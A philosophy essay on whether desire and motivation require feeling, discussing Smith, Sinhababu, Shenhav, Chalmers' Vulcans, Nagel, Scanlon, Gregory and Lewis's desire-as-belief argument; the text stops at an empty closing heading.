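Mogensen wants his wife to be happy even when he isn't thinking about it, and presumably even when he is asleep. If a desire were simply a feeling, he would stop wanting this whenever he fell asleep and start again when he woke.

The usual reply is that a standing desire is a disposition to feel. A glass is fragile even when nothing is breaking it, and a husband can be disposed to feel pleasure at the thought of his wife's happiness even while he is asleep. Smithies defines a desire as a feeling when it is active and a disposition to have that feeling the rest of the time. Mogensen suggests something similar about anger. Someone who has been angry with her sister for years hasn't felt angry the whole time, but she readily does when they meet. Some researchers call such a lasting state a sentiment, to distinguish it from an emotion.

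Dispositions to feel can account for desires during sleep, but they raise other difficulties. Smithies describes Barbara, who is watching a game in a bar and asks the bartender not to change the channel. When he agrees, she feels nothing, because she is depressed. Smithies says that depression has masked her disposition to be pleased without removing it. He grants that the difference between masking and removing is hard to explain in more basic terms, but adds that everyone who believes in dispositions has this problem. It makes the theory hard to test, because if a patient lost all feeling and went on pursuing things, a defender could say that his dispositions to feel were still there but blocked.

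Roughley objects that such dispositions are too easy to have. You may be disposed to enjoy many foods you have never heard of, but you don't want any of them. He also thinks that people can want something without imagining it. For example, you might want to go to a concert a friend recommends, knowing only that she is sure you will enjoy it. Smithies might answer that you would be pleased if you did imagine a good evening out, however vaguely.

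The more serious worry is whether a disposition to feel can motivate action. Suppose a man books a holiday because his wife would love it, but feels nothing as he does so. If his desire is only a disposition to feel, it is unclear what moves him. Roughley concludes that on such a theory our desires wouldn't motivate us at all, and we would act on our beliefs about what we want. One reply is that a single underlying state both disposes the man to feel pleased and moves him to act.

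### One state behind the feeling and the action

In *Humean Nature* (2017), Sinhababu defends Hume's thesis as an empirical claim about human beings. *Précis of Humean Nature* (Sinhababu 2018) keeps the belief-desire model of action but adds a "Hedonic Aspect" to desire. When the desired end becomes more probable, the desire causes pleasure roughly in proportion to its strength multiplied by the increase in probability. If Ruth learns that the chance of a repair has risen from 30 to 50 per cent, she should be about twice as pleased as if it had risen to 40. Vividly imagining the end also causes pleasure, and a fall in its probability causes displeasure.

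In his doctoral dissertation, *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, Sinhababu (2008) held that a desire must be able to produce both motivation and feeling, so a state that moved someone but could never please or displease her would not count. But a belief about how to get what you want triggers the motivation, whereas new evidence or a vivid image triggers the feeling. His example is his own aversion to being naked in public. When he vividly imagines being naked in public, he has the feeling without being motivated to do anything, and when he gets dressed in the morning, he is motivated without having the feeling.

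So Sinhababu can accept that Ruth felt nothing on the stairs, but not that she was pursuing a goal that could never have pleased or disappointed her. In *Reply to Symposiasts* (2018), he adds that a strong desire can be calmer than a weak one if its object is less vivid, which might explain why a glass of wine she can see stirs Ruth more than the prospect of a dry ceiling next winter.

Sinhababu's main evidence is that motivation and feeling tend to go together, even in cases where philosophers have thought no desire was involved. People who keep promises out of a sense of duty become anxious when they may have to break one, and are relieved when they find a way to keep it. Sinhababu says people react this way when they are averse to something. He argues that a belief about duty doesn't have these effects by itself, and that if his opponents add them to the belief, they are describing a desire.

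This is a good argument against someone who thinks that belief alone motivates action, but a weaker one against Carruthers, who holds that people enjoy making progress towards their goals and dislike obstacles. If goals alter how things feel, the same correlation would appear even if the goals themselves involved no feeling. The influence might also run from feelings to desires. *Emotions as Modulators of Desire* argues that emotions change the strength of our desires without being part of them, so that fear of an escaped tiger strengthens the desire to run and weakens the desire to look brave. To decide between these accounts, researchers would have to find people who pursue a goal and are neither pleased when they reach it nor disappointed when they fail.

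Peter Railton's theory also connects feeling to motivation, but gives feeling the main role. On his account, a desire is a favourable affective attitude towards an outcome, and this attitude prompts and then regulates the motivation to pursue that outcome. If the outcome turns out worse than expected, the attitude becomes less favourable and the person tries less hard to get it next time. This describes well how people learn what is worth wanting. Railton wouldn't call a state without affect a desire, but his account doesn't show that such a state couldn't motivate anyone.

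### Could feelings explain all motivated behaviour?

In *The affective gradient hypothesis*, the psychologist Amitai Shenhav proposes that affect is the only kind of value that drives action, and that feelings may be enough to explain all motivated behaviour, whether impulsive or planned. He leaves out habits and other behaviour that doesn't depend on the value of its outcome.

In his theory, every situation a person is in, remembers or imagines comes with some affect. The easier a situation is to bring to mind, the more noticeable its affect. Someone writing a grant application might have in mind the pleasure of submitting it, the misery of missing the deadline, her growing hunger and an email that has just arrived. Each possible action makes some of these outcomes more likely and others less likely. Together they form a kind of slope, and she moves along it towards what she expects to feel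 good and away from what she expects to feel bad. When hunger becomes more noticeable than the deadline, she goes to lunch.

Shenhav argues that this solves a problem about goals. Psychologists can explain fairly well how people direct their attention once they have a goal, but not how they come to have that goal at a given moment or when they drop it for another. He solves the problem by denying that goals are causes. In his theory, the writer's goal is just a pattern in what she currently expects to feel. The same would apply to the people in the last section who watched moving dots and pressed a key. According to most theories, they keep the experimenter's instruction in mind as a goal. In Shenhav's theory, they need to know only which key goes with which direction and how it would feel to do the task well or badly.

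This goes well beyond Carruthers, since Ruth would need affect all the way down the stairs, not only when she formed her intention. Shenhav also thinks people may not need Carruthers' common scale of valence, because several feelings can influence action at once without the brain first adding them up. Carruthers denies that we act in order to feel good, but Shenhav writes that people make decisions "because they serve to optimize affect", which is hard to distinguish from motivational hedonism.

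Shenhav presents a theory and reports no new experiments. He cites studies in which measures of affect predicted people's choices better than the objective value of the rewards did. This is useful evidence that affect matters, but objective value is a weak comparison. The same £10 can be worth more to one person than to another, so affect could predict choices better than the sum of money does, yet no better than an estimate of personal value that involved no feeling. He also cites work connecting mistakes with both unpleasant feelings and greater effort afterwards. This fits his theory, but a person whose goal of doing well motivated them without affect would also try harder after a mistake, and might feel bad as well.

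"Expected affect" is also ambiguous. If the writer winces when she thinks of the missed deadline, affect is moving her now. But she could also calmly predict that she would feel terrible, just as she might predict that a stranger would, and that prediction is a belief about a feeling. Shenhav clearly means affect felt now, since he says that imagined outcomes evoke it, but evidence that people act on what they expect to feel doesn't always distinguish the present feeling from the prediction.

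Shenhav's definition of affect makes his theory even harder to test. It includes states people would call neutral and feelings that last only an instant, so someone who reported feeling "nothing much" would still be reporting affect. If every thought has some affect, no one could find an action caused by a thought without it. Researchers could still check whether changes in affect predict when people switch tasks or give up, and Shenhav recommends measuring affect throughout an experiment, including feelings unrelated to the task. He also lists as an open question how far motivated behaviour can persist without affect, for instance because people follow a rule or because the brain keeps a task goal active. Carruthers' claim that goals can motivate action without affect depends on the answer.

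## The view that desires without feeling are enough

In Shenhav's theory, Ruth must keep feeling something to keep walking down the stairs. Many philosophers think she needs only a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and that a desire need not involve any feeling. Michael Smith gave the best-known argument for this view in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987).

### From having a motive to having a desire

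Smith's argument is about motivating reasons, which explain what someone does by showing what he is after. Holton (2009), in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, illustrates the term with a man standing on another person's foot. He has a reason to get off, whether or not he cares about it. But he stays because he wants to hurt the other person and believes that this hurts, and only this second reason is a motivating one. He may also be drunk, which might explain why he thought this was the best way to hurt someone, but his drunkenness isn't a motivating reason because it doesn't show what he is after.

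Smith starts from the claim that anyone with a motivating reason has a goal. If Ruth wasn't trying to achieve anything by going downstairs, something may have caused her to go, but she had no motive.

The next step uses direction of fit to explain what it is to have a goal. Elizabeth Anscombe, who made the idea famous, imagined a man going round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose the man has eggs on his list but comes out without any. He has made a mistake in his shopping, and he can't put it right by crossing out "eggs". But if the detective has written down "eggs", the mistake is in the record, and the detective should correct it. The two pieces of paper might have the same words on them, but the man's purchases ought to match his list, whereas the detective's record ought to match the purchases. A goal is like the shopping list, and a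 belief is like the detective's record.

Smith wanted a less metaphorical account, since nobody thinks the world has literally made a mistake when a roof leaks. He distinguished beliefs from desires by what each tends to do. If Ruth believes that the roof is sound, her belief will tend to disappear when she sees water coming through it. If she wants the roof to be sound, her desire will tend to persist and dispose her to get the roof mended.

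Finally, Smith argues that a state of this second sort is a desire. It can't be a belief, because no single state could both give way to contrary evidence and persist despite it. So anyone who has a motivating reason has a desire, along with a belief about how to satisfy it. Smith doesn't mention feeling in any of these steps, and according to Holton, he explicitly denies that desires must feel like anything. Hunger might be an exception, but when a hungry person is distracted, it is hard to tell whether the feeling has gone or she has stopped noticing it. In 2024, looking back on his later book *The Moral Problem*, Smith still sided with Hume about motivation.

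Critics have found beliefs and desires that don't behave as Smith describes. Someone might go on believing that a roof is sound while water drips through it, or stop wanting a job after failing to get it. It is also unclear what it means to "see" that a belief is false. If seeing is itself a kind of belief, Smith has used belief to explain belief. If it means only that things look a certain way, the account is wrong, since a stick in water looks bent and almost everyone still believes it is straight. A defender can answer that Smith was describing how beliefs and desires tend to behave, or can look for a better account of direction of fit.

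Holton questions the claim that no state can have both directions of fit. Suppose that believing racism is wrong also disposes a person to fight it. She should give up the belief if she gets good evidence that racism isn't wrong, but she is disposed to change how much racism there is. Since these are different things, one state can have both directions of fit without contradiction. Holton thinks Smith can then only give the weaker reply that such states would add nothing to our explanations. Philip Pettit had already complained, in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), that Smith missed the central issue and gave no argument that would settle it in the Humeans' favour. But this objection helps people who think beliefs can motivate, and most of them don't think action requires feeling either.

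A more serious limitation is that Smith leaves feeling out only of his definition of desire. You can define a clock as a device for telling the time without mentioning springs, but a wind-up clock will still stop if you take out its spring. Similarly, affect might be what makes human desires work, even if it isn't part of what "desire" means. Carruthers could accept most of what Smith says about Ruth. He would call the state that takes her downstairs an intention, and add that she needed affect to form it. Smith explains what it is to have a goal but not how people form goals, which Carruthers thinks involves affect.

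### Hume's calm passions

Hume thought that people often act on desires they barely feel. He called these calm passions, and his examples include benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children. A father can make his daughter's packed lunch every morning without feeling a rush of tenderness, and we know what he wants for her mainly because he makes the lunches. Hume thought people mistake such passions for reason because reason also operates without stirring emotion.

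Hume thought that a calm passion could be strong. He wrote that what we call strength of mind is the calm passions prevailing over the violent ones. When Ruth walks past her neighbour's open door and the glass of wine, Hume would say that a calm desire, rather than her reason, has overcome a more excited desire.

Hume's calm passions are an imperfect precedent for Smith's view. Hume wrote that they produce little emotion rather than none, so they might be affect that is too faint to notice. His opponents can also object that he has made his thesis impossible to refute, because whenever someone seems to act on reason alone, he can say that there was a passion too calm to feel. A Humean can avoid this objection by defining a "passion" as whatever gives a person her ends, but then the thesis no longer settles whether those ends depend on affect.

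### Vulcans and Phenumb

Chalmers describes philosophical Vulcans, conscious beings who see, think and act but never experience pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. The name comes from *Star Trek*, although the Vulcans in the series do have emotions, which they have learned to control. Chalmers knows of no human being who is a philosophical Vulcan. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, doesn't feel physical pain and has little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, but she has plenty of positive experiences.

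A Vulcan might spend years on a scientific problem or help the people around her because she judges these things important, though she wouldn't order a dish just for pleasure or lose her temper. She would take on smaller projects that served her larger goals, and do whatever she thought would advance them. Chalmers says desires normally function this way, and he finds it hard to deny that she has desires.

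Chalmers also thinks that ordinary people resemble Vulcans some of the time, since we do many mundane things that have no associated affect and bring us no pleasure. Putting the recycling out might be an example. But this example raises the same doubts as Ruth's errand. The overflowing box may be annoying you too slightly for you to notice, or you may be carrying out a plan you formed when it did annoy you. Chalmers also has some scientific support, because the neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes the brain's "wanting" from its "liking".

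Vulcans, as Chalmers describes them, have only non-affective desires. He borrows the distinction between affective and non-affective desires from Melinda Vadas, who drew it in 1984. Chang and Heathwood, among others, have also used it. Affective desires are grounded in affect, such as wanting to eat fine food because you will enjoy it. As an example of a non-affective desire, Chalmers says that his own desire to advance science can rest on his judgement that advancing science is important, without any feeling. He suggests calling affective desires "Humean" and non-affective ones "Kantian", but admits that the labels probably misrepresent both philosophers.

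Chalmers' Vulcan wants to advance science because she has judged that it matters. Smith's argument doesn't require desires to come from judgements in this way, and Humeans usually deny that a judgement can produce a new desire without help from an old one. If they are right, a Vulcan needs at least one desire to begin with, perhaps an inborn desire to do whatever is most important, much as human babies are born wanting milk. Otherwise, her judgement could be enough. So even if Vulcans are possible, we don't yet know whether a non-affective desire or a belief about value ultimately motivates them.

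The judgement helps Chalmers with Quinn's radio man, whose urge to turn on radios seems to give him no reason to do so. Chalmers thinks the man does want the radios on and has some reason to turn them on, though not an especially good one. A Vulcan scientist is in a better position because she thinks her research is worth doing and can explain why.

In 1999, Carruthers invented a similar character, Phenumb, whom Chalmers calls a partial Vulcan. Phenumb can feel pain, but his desires have no affect, so he feels nothing whether or not he gets what he wants. Sinhababu thinks that a state which could never please or disappoint us isn't a desire. To refute him, researchers would have to find someone like Phenumb.

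Carruthers, who invented Phenumb, later argued that intentional action depends on affect, but he limits that claim to beings like us, and Phenumb isn't quite like us. In Carruthers' current terms, Phenumb would have goals but no affective desires. Since Phenumb still feels pain, affect might have formed a few of his goals, such as keeping his hand off the stove. It is harder to see how he could have come to want a career or a clean kitchen if he formed his goals the way Carruthers thinks people do.

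### Do thermostats want things?

If desires need no feeling, a theory of desire has to identify them by what they do. Anscombe wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". But people can want something without trying to get it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Janet craves a yellow mango but isn't willing to go out and buy one. Theories of this kind therefore appeal to dispositions. Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, quotes Robert Stalnaker's version, on which you desire something if you are disposed to do whatever would make it likelier to happen, supposing that all your beliefs were true. Stalnaker defines belief similarly, by how it disposes you to act given your desires.

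The theory may be too permissive, since it seems to attribute desires to thermostats and companies. The sensor reading of a thermostat set to 20 degrees changes with the temperature of the room, as a belief should change with the facts. The setting stays the same when the room is too cold and causes the boiler to come on, as a desire should persist and cause action when it is unsatisfied. If the reading counts as a belief, the setting seems to count as a desire for the room to be at 20 degrees. A company fits the description better. It gathers information about its market, makes plans and changes them when they fail, and people naturally say that it wants to expand.

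One can exclude the thermostat by requiring that a desire be able to combine with many different beliefs and compete with other desires. When the boiler breaks down, the thermostat goes on sending the same signal. A person who wanted the room to be warm could shut the window or borrow a heater, depending on what she believed would work, and she might put up with the cold if she also wanted to save money. This requirement seems right, but it doesn't give a sharp boundary, since engineers can always build a slightly more flexible thermostat.

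Companies are flexible enough to pass this test, but they are poor examples of motivation without affect because the people who run them have feelings. A company may expand because its directors would be delighted by growth and its staff are afraid of losing their jobs. Even if we say that the company itself wants to expand, its behaviour depends on affect in its directors and staff.

Smithies uses zombies to raise the problem instead. These are beings that function just as conscious beings do but have no experiences. If a Vulcan has desires because she is disposed to pursue things, a zombie with the same dispositions has them too. Chalmers is willing to grant this for the sake of argument. The conclusion matters if desires are supposed to give a being moral status, but it needn't trouble someone interested only in what causes action.

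An agent can behave flexibly and still not seem to really want something. Holton cites another of Anscombe's examples, in which someone says "I want a pin" for no apparent reason. When you hand him one, he thanks you, says his wish is gratified and puts it down. Most of us would hesitate to say he really wanted the pin. Holton wonders whether this is because the man takes no pleasure in getting it, or in the prospect of getting it. But the man also has no use for the pin. If he had calmly used it to mend a hem, we would probably have said he wanted it, without asking how he felt.

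Hopes and wishes have the same direction of fit as desires, so Smith uses the broader term "pro-attitude" to cover them all. Holton also worries that if any state that gets someone to act counts as a pro-attitude, the claim that every action comes from one is true but uninformative. To avoid this, Smith has to say what else desires have in common, and then some actions may turn out not to come from desires. Holton suggests that actions which come from intentions may be examples. You can't decide to want to go to the dentist in the way you can decide to go, yet the intention to go seems able to get you there.

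This leaves Smith with an awkward choice. If he counts Ruth's intention as a desire, his claim that she had one becomes rather easy to satisfy. If he doesn't, she may have gone downstairs without a desire. Neither answer requires her to have felt anything. The objection that such desires are attributed too easily is a good one against the claim that all motivation requires desire, but it is much weaker against the claim that people can be motivated without affect, because an intention without feeling would show that just as well.

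### Is a motivated Vulcan possible?

Most readers can imagine a Vulcan at work in her laboratory, but this is not very strong evidence that there could be one. People who knew no chemistry could easily have imagined water without hydrogen, which is impossible, and we may likewise know too little about motivation to see that a Vulcan is impossible.

Smithies borrows Fred Feldman's example of an injured motorcyclist who can be pleased that he survived, even though a powerful anaesthetic has left him unable to feel any sensations. A reader who pictures a Vulcan as someone whose body is numb may therefore be imagining someone who still has quite a lot of pleasure. A Vulcan can't be pleased by a result, bothered by a gap in the data, or curious in any sense that involves feeling. Without all of that, it is less obvious why she would stay in the laboratory.

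In *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, Shepherd considers the reply that Vulcans are impossible because sophisticated thinking always involves valence. Mental effort feels unpleasant, for example, and it can be pleasant when ideas come easily. Shepherd agrees that human thinking is full of such experiences, but doubts that thinking must involve them in every possible mind. One reason he gives is that we easily talk about unconscious desires and preferences. This may show that a preference needn't be felt, but an unconscious preference could still involve unconscious affect.

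Chalmers quotes a remark of Kant's that conflicts with this view. In his lectures on metaphysics, Kant asks what would happen if we took the capacity for pleasure and displeasure away from all rational beings, however much we increased their knowledge. He answers that "they would cognize all objects without being moved by them", and that everything would be the same to them. The remark is surprising because Holton attributes to Kant the view that judging an act to be morally right can be enough to motivate someone to do it. It also makes the appeal to imagination look weak, since Kant and Chalmers imagine much the same being but only Chalmers thinks she would act.

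As well as appealing to imagination, Chalmers points out that many perceptions and thoughts seem to have little or no affect, and that standard scientific models of affect allow for neutral states. This is a good reason to think that a being could be conscious without affect, but it doesn't show that such a being could be motivated, because a neutral experience of a white wall doesn't move anyone to do anything. He then argues that if we can have motivation without affect, it is hard to see why there couldn't be motivation without even the capacity for affect. But motivation that involves no affect at the time could still depend on earlier affect, as human goals do if Carruthers is right.

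A better way to defend the possibility of Vulcans would be to explain how one could work. Suppose a being without affect could acquire and store goals, and plan and act flexibly to achieve them. Kant's side would then have to deny that any of this amounted to motivation, and the dispute would be mostly about what that word means. Even so, the possibility of such a being would refute only the claim that every possible agent needs affect, and wouldn't help us find out what got Ruth to her meeting.

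### What Vulcans would be owed

The disputants also disagree on a separate question, whether a Vulcan would have moral status, meaning that she would matter for her own sake. Chalmers thinks that Vulcans would matter about as much as humans do, and that it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour's drive. He also considers people whose feelings are extremely faint. If they matter as much as everyone else, it is odd that losing the last trace of feeling would make an enormous difference to someone's moral status. If they matter much less, then so do actual people with a narrow emotional range, which he also finds monstrous.

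Smithies replies that it would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest for your own convenience, although a rainforest has no moral status and matters because of its effects on others. In his view, a being has moral status only if things can be good or bad for it, which requires attitudes that give it reasons to act. He thinks only attitudes involving a disposition to feel pleasure or displeasure can give it such reasons. If so, nothing would be good or bad for a Vulcan, however hard she worked. Chalmers answers that killing her would be just as bad if it affected nobody else.

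Luke Roelofs takes a position between them, holding that a being has moral status if it has conscious states that motivate it. These states include pleasures and pains, and may include conscious beliefs about what is worth doing, so Vulcans would qualify if such beliefs can motivate them. Chalmers finds this more plausible than Smithies' view, but worries that it would exclude a being with a rich life of conscious thought but no motivation to act.

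Mogensen agrees with Smithies that nothing can benefit or harm a being without affect, but thinks we could still wrong it. He imagines Artemis, who governs her actions by rational judgement and never feels joy, sorrow, pleasure or pain. We owe other people respect for their choices as well as concern for their welfare, which is why you shouldn't slip meat into your vegan housemate's stew, even if you are worried about her health. If that respect doesn't depend on welfare, we may owe it to Artemis too. Mogensen leaves open whether she would also have to be conscious.

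## The view that beliefs alone can motivate

Humeans think a Vulcan's judgement that science matters could motivate her only in combination with a desire she already had, while anti-Humeans think she may not need such a desire. If anti-Humeans are right about humans too, Ruth's belief that she ought to go to the meeting could have motivated her to go downstairs without any affect, then or earlier, and Carruthers' argument would fail.

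### What a belief might do

Ruth's belief might have produced a new desire to go downstairs, without help from any earlier desire, and that desire might then have led her to go. Or the belief might have led her to go by itself, with no separate desire involved. Thomas Nagel considered both kinds of view at the start of *The possibility of altruism* (1970). According to *Desire, Judgment, and Reason*, he denied that ethical motivation has to involve a desire. T. M. Scanlon, Warren Quinn and Joseph Raz, among others, have since argued that desires are not simply given to us before we start to reason, which makes it easier to hold that beliefs produce them.

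Sinhababu, like most Humeans, denies that a belief can do either. Bramble (2018), in *Evaluative Beliefs First*, takes nearly the opposite view, that we want things only because we think they're valuable.

Carruthers takes an intermediate position. He denies that a value belief can motivate anyone by itself, but he allows that Daniel's belief about insects could make the rescue attractive to him even if he had no earlier desire to be kind to them. The belief would then have produced a desire with the help of affect. Carruthers must deny that it could have produced a desire or an intention without any affect.

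### Tomorrow's hunger

Nagel models his view on prudence. In an example of Philippa Foot's, a man goes shopping today because otherwise he will be hungry tomorrow. He isn't hungry now, so present hunger can't be his motive. A Humean will say the man must at least have a present desire not to be hungry tomorrow.

Nagel agrees that the man has this desire but asks where it came from. He distinguishes unmotivated desires, like hunger, which just come over us, from motivated desires, which we arrive at by deliberating. He thinks that whatever explains a motivated desire also explains the action, and that the explanation need not include a further desire. The shopper's knowledge that he will be hungry tomorrow explains both why he wants to prevent that hunger and why he goes to the shop. On Nagel's account, a person who sees the present as only one time among others will treat tomorrow's hunger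 as a reason to act today. Nagel then argues similarly for altruism, starting from the thought that each of us is only one person among others.

Nagel still has to explain why it seems obvious that the man wants to avoid being hungry. He answers that this follows from the description of what the man did. If someone shops in order not to be hungry tomorrow, it is correct to say that he wants not to be hungry tomorrow, but that doesn't mean the desire helped cause his shopping.

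In *A Niggle at Nagel*, Pigden objects that this shows much less than Nagel's admirers think. "He wanted to avoid hunger" may follow from "he shopped in order to avoid hunger", but the desire could still be a cause of the shopping. Similarly, "there was a murderer" follows from "there was a murder", even though murderers help cause murders. Pigden thinks Nagel has at most refuted one poor argument for Humeanism, namely that because we can always ascribe a desire, a desire helped cause the action.

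This seems right, but the Humean still needs other evidence that the shopper's desire had any effect. Carruthers proposes, more specifically, that the shopper imagines an empty fridge tomorrow and finds the thought unpleasant now. Nagel's description of the case doesn't rule this out. Patients with brain damage may provide a test, if some of them foresee trouble perfectly well but feel nothing about it.

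### Seeing what the situation requires

In 1978 John McDowell used Nagel's argument to defend a view about morality. Suppose Ruth finds an old man struggling to get his shopping up the stairs. If she is kind, she sees that he needs help and picks up a bag. We can say that she wanted to help him, but McDowell thinks we say so only because we already understand her as acting on what she saw. On his account, the desire isn't something extra that had to be added to her view of the situation before she could act on it.

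A Humean will point out that someone else could see the same man and walk past. McDowell replies that this unkind person may know how heavy the bags are and how many stairs there are, but hasn't fully appreciated, as Ruth has, that the situation calls for help. *Categorical Moral Requirements* (2022), which defends McDowell, also discusses his idea that a moral requirement "silences" other considerations. While the man needs Ruth, the pleasure of the wine gives her no reason to walk on, so she doesn't weigh it against his need.

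If that is how kind people decide, Carruthers is wrong that people always weigh their options on a common scale of valence. But McDowell's view may leave room for affect. He objects to a sharp division between the mind's capacity to know and its passions, so the kind of seeing he has in mind may include being troubled by the old man's difficulty. In that case Ruth's view of the situation would move her without a separate desire, but affect would still be involved.

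His view is also hard to test, because he can say of anybody who walks past that they didn't really see. Pigden complains that a similar defence, which appeals to rationality, makes a view too easy to defend. He imagines a rational mantis from Mars who finds human brains delicious and knows it is wrong to eat them. If this knowledge doesn't stop her, someone who thinks moral beliefs motivate rational beings can say she wasn't fully rational.

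Scanlon's version, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), is about judgements rather than perception. He takes a reason to be a consideration that counts in favour of something. When a rational person judges that she has compelling reason to do something, she normally comes to intend to do it, and in his view her judgement is enough to explain the intention. He also gives an account of what people often mean by "desire". On this account, Ruth's desire for her neighbour's wine consists in her attention returning repeatedly to the wine and to what would be good about drinking it. She can have such a desire even if she judges that she has no good reason to stop for a drink.

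Scanlon's view challenges Carruthers more directly than McDowell's does, because Scanlon goes straight from a judgement to an intention, and Carruthers thinks people need affect for that step. But Scanlon is describing what rational people normally do, and he doesn't say what happens in their brains. Carruthers could agree that Ruth normally intends to do what she judges she has most reason to do, and add that her judgement leads to an intention by changing how the options feel to her.

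### Desires as beliefs about reasons

Alex Gregory thinks it is a mistake to ask whether beliefs or desires motivate us, because some beliefs are desires. He defends this view in his book *Desire as Belief* (2021) and in an earlier chapter, *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*. To want to do something, on his account, is to believe that you have some reason to do it. If you have lost your scarf and believe that this gives you a reason to buy another, then you want to buy one. (Some computational models of the brain also treat preferences as beliefs, but as beliefs about what the agent will observe.)

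One attraction of the view is that it lets Humeans keep saying that only desires motivate and anti-Humeans that moral beliefs do. It also explains why people reconsider their desires when they learn more. If I offer you a spare plane ticket to China and ask whether you want it, you will probably think about the food, the sights and the weather rather than examine your feelings.

Gregory answers the objection from direction of fit much as Holton did, by saying that one state can have both directions if they concern different things. Ruth's belief that she has a reason to go to the meeting should fit the facts about her reasons, and it also disposes her to go.

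Hunger is a harder case, since it seems to be a desire to eat but not a belief about anything. Gregory separates the feeling in your stomach from the desire to eat. You can want dessert without being hungry, and he says that someone on a religious fast can be hungry without wanting food, because she thinks her hunger gives her no reason to eat. The dessert example is good, but the fast is less convincing, because someone who smells fresh bread on the second day of a fast would probably say that she wants it very much and is refusing to eat it.

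Gregory also discusses a woman with terrible teeth who insists that she doesn't want to go to the dentist. When she gets into a taxi, she may say without any sense of contradiction, "I want to go to the dentist, please". Gregory takes her first statement to mean only that she doesn't want the pain. If he is right, people who say they don't want to go to a meeting may also be talking about one aspect of it, which weakens Mogensen's argument for an affective sense of "want".

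But many people believe they have excellent reasons to do something and still don't do it. Gregory describes a smoker who knows she should quit and carries on smoking. He thinks she obviously wants to quit but can't motivate herself to. In his view, desire has the power to motivate people but doesn't always do so, just as beer has the power to make people drunk but doesn't always do so. He says much the same about people with depression.

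This protects Gregory's theory of desire but makes it less useful for showing that people can act without affect. If beliefs about reasons have a power to motivate that sometimes goes unused, something must determine when people use it. Carruthers could accept Gregory's definition and say that affect determines this.

### From the drink to the coin

Nagel and Christine Korsgaard also challenge Humeans about actions that seem to favour their view. Putting a coin in a vending machine because you are thirsty looks like a simple case of a desire and a belief producing an action. But, as Finlay explains in *Motivation to the Means*, Nagel found it puzzling that thirst should get anyone to put a coin in a slot. Thirst makes you want to drink, and you know how vending machines work, but it isn't clear how this knowledge combines with your thirst to make you reach for your purse.

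A Humean might say that human minds just happen to work that way. Korsgaard answers that we can imagine a creature who works out how to get a drink but isn't moved to do it. We could even imagine one who is moved to do whatever it thinks will make it thirstier. People who use the coin don't seem to act only because their minds happen to work that way, since they can see that it makes sense to do what will get them what they want. If recognising this reason moves them, a desire isn't enough to explain even why they buy a drink.

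Finlay replies that the puzzle depends on too narrow an idea of what a desire moves people to do. A father who wants his children to be happy can't perform their happiness, so if his desire motivates him at all, it must motivate him to do whatever he thinks would help make them happy. In the same way, wanting a drink includes being motivated to do what you think will get you one, so the motivation doesn't have to be transferred from getting the drink to inserting the coin. If asked what you were doing at the machine, you would probably say "getting a drink".

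This motivation can be weak. Someone carrying only his treasured commemorative coins may want a drink but refuse to spend them, though he may watch for another way to get one. Finlay counts such mental activity as part of wanting, so he has to say that a person who wants something always has at least a little motivation towards what she believes would get it. Noggle thinks people sometimes have none, as when somebody knows she would be better off changing the cat's litter but can't get motivated to do it. Finlay would have to say either that she has some faint motivation or that she doesn't want the benefits at that moment, and both claims would be hard to check.

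Finlay's reply is a good defence of the Humean view for anyone who already thinks of desire as a form of motivation. It doesn't show that affect is necessary or that the process has to start from a desire. Noggle describes how someone who thinks belief is enough to motivate could explain the same behaviour. Ruth believes that the roof ought to be mended and that her vote would help, so she comes to believe that she ought to vote. Each belief of this kind leads to another, much as theorems follow from axioms, until she believes that she ought to find her keys.

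### Lewis's argument

In *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, David Lewis (1999) tried to show that a desire can't be the same thing as a belief about what is good. He describes a philosophy department choosing between two job candidates, Meane and Neiss. Neiss is an old friend of yours and is pleasant and fair-minded. Meane is quite the opposite but is a slightly better philosopher. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that this appointment would be better overall. An anti-Humean will say that your belief has moved you against your desires. Lewis answers that you also desired to hire the best candidate, although this desire was a cold one, and that "nobody ever said that only the warm desires can move us".

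So Lewis and his opponent agree that you can vote without enthusiasm. They disagree about whether your cold desire is anything more than your belief that hiring Meane would be good. Lewis argued against the proposal that a rational person wants something exactly as much as she believes it would be good, and he published a simpler version of his argument in 1996.

Let A be the proposition that Ruth's building gets a new roof, and let G be the proposition that A is good. To keep things simple, a new roof is either good or not, and both belief and desire run from 0 to 1. P(G) is how strongly Ruth believes G, and D(A) is how much she wants A. The proposal is then:

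D(A) = P(G)

Lewis also assumes that learning A doesn't change how desirable A is. How much Ruth wants a new roof depends on how good things would be if she had one, and learning that she will get one doesn't seem to change that.

If the proposal is a rule of rationality, it must still hold after Ruth learns A. Her belief in G will then be P(G | A), the probability of G given A, and so her desire will be P(G | A) as well. But by Lewis's assumption it will also be the same as it was before, when it was P(G). So the proposal requires that:

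P(G | A) = P(G)

This can be true at one moment and false the next. Suppose Ruth at first thinks that A and G are each 50% likely and independent of each other. Then a neighbour who is never wrong about the committee tells her that if a new roof is a bad idea, the committee will certainly buy one. This rules out the case in which a new roof is a bad idea and the building doesn't get one, so Ruth learns that at least one of A and G is true.

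| | Before the remark | After the remark |
|---|---|---|
| New roof, and it is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| New roof, and it isn't good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| No new roof, but one would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| No new roof, and one wouldn't be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Before the remark, P(G) was 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. P(G | A) was also 1/2, because a new roof was good in half of the cases with one. After the remark, P(G) is 2/3, but P(G | A) is still 1/2. According to the proposal, Ruth should now want a new roof to degree 2/3, and if she then learns that she is getting one, she should want it to degree 1/2. According to Lewis's assumption, the news should not change how much she wants it. Ruth can't satisfy both, even though she updated her beliefs in the standard way.

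Different information can make the gap larger. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, use the information that A and G are not both true. With the same starting numbers, P(G) would fall to 1/3 and P(G | A) to 0. So, as Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief*, it doesn't help much to say that desires only roughly match beliefs about goodness.

### What the replies give up

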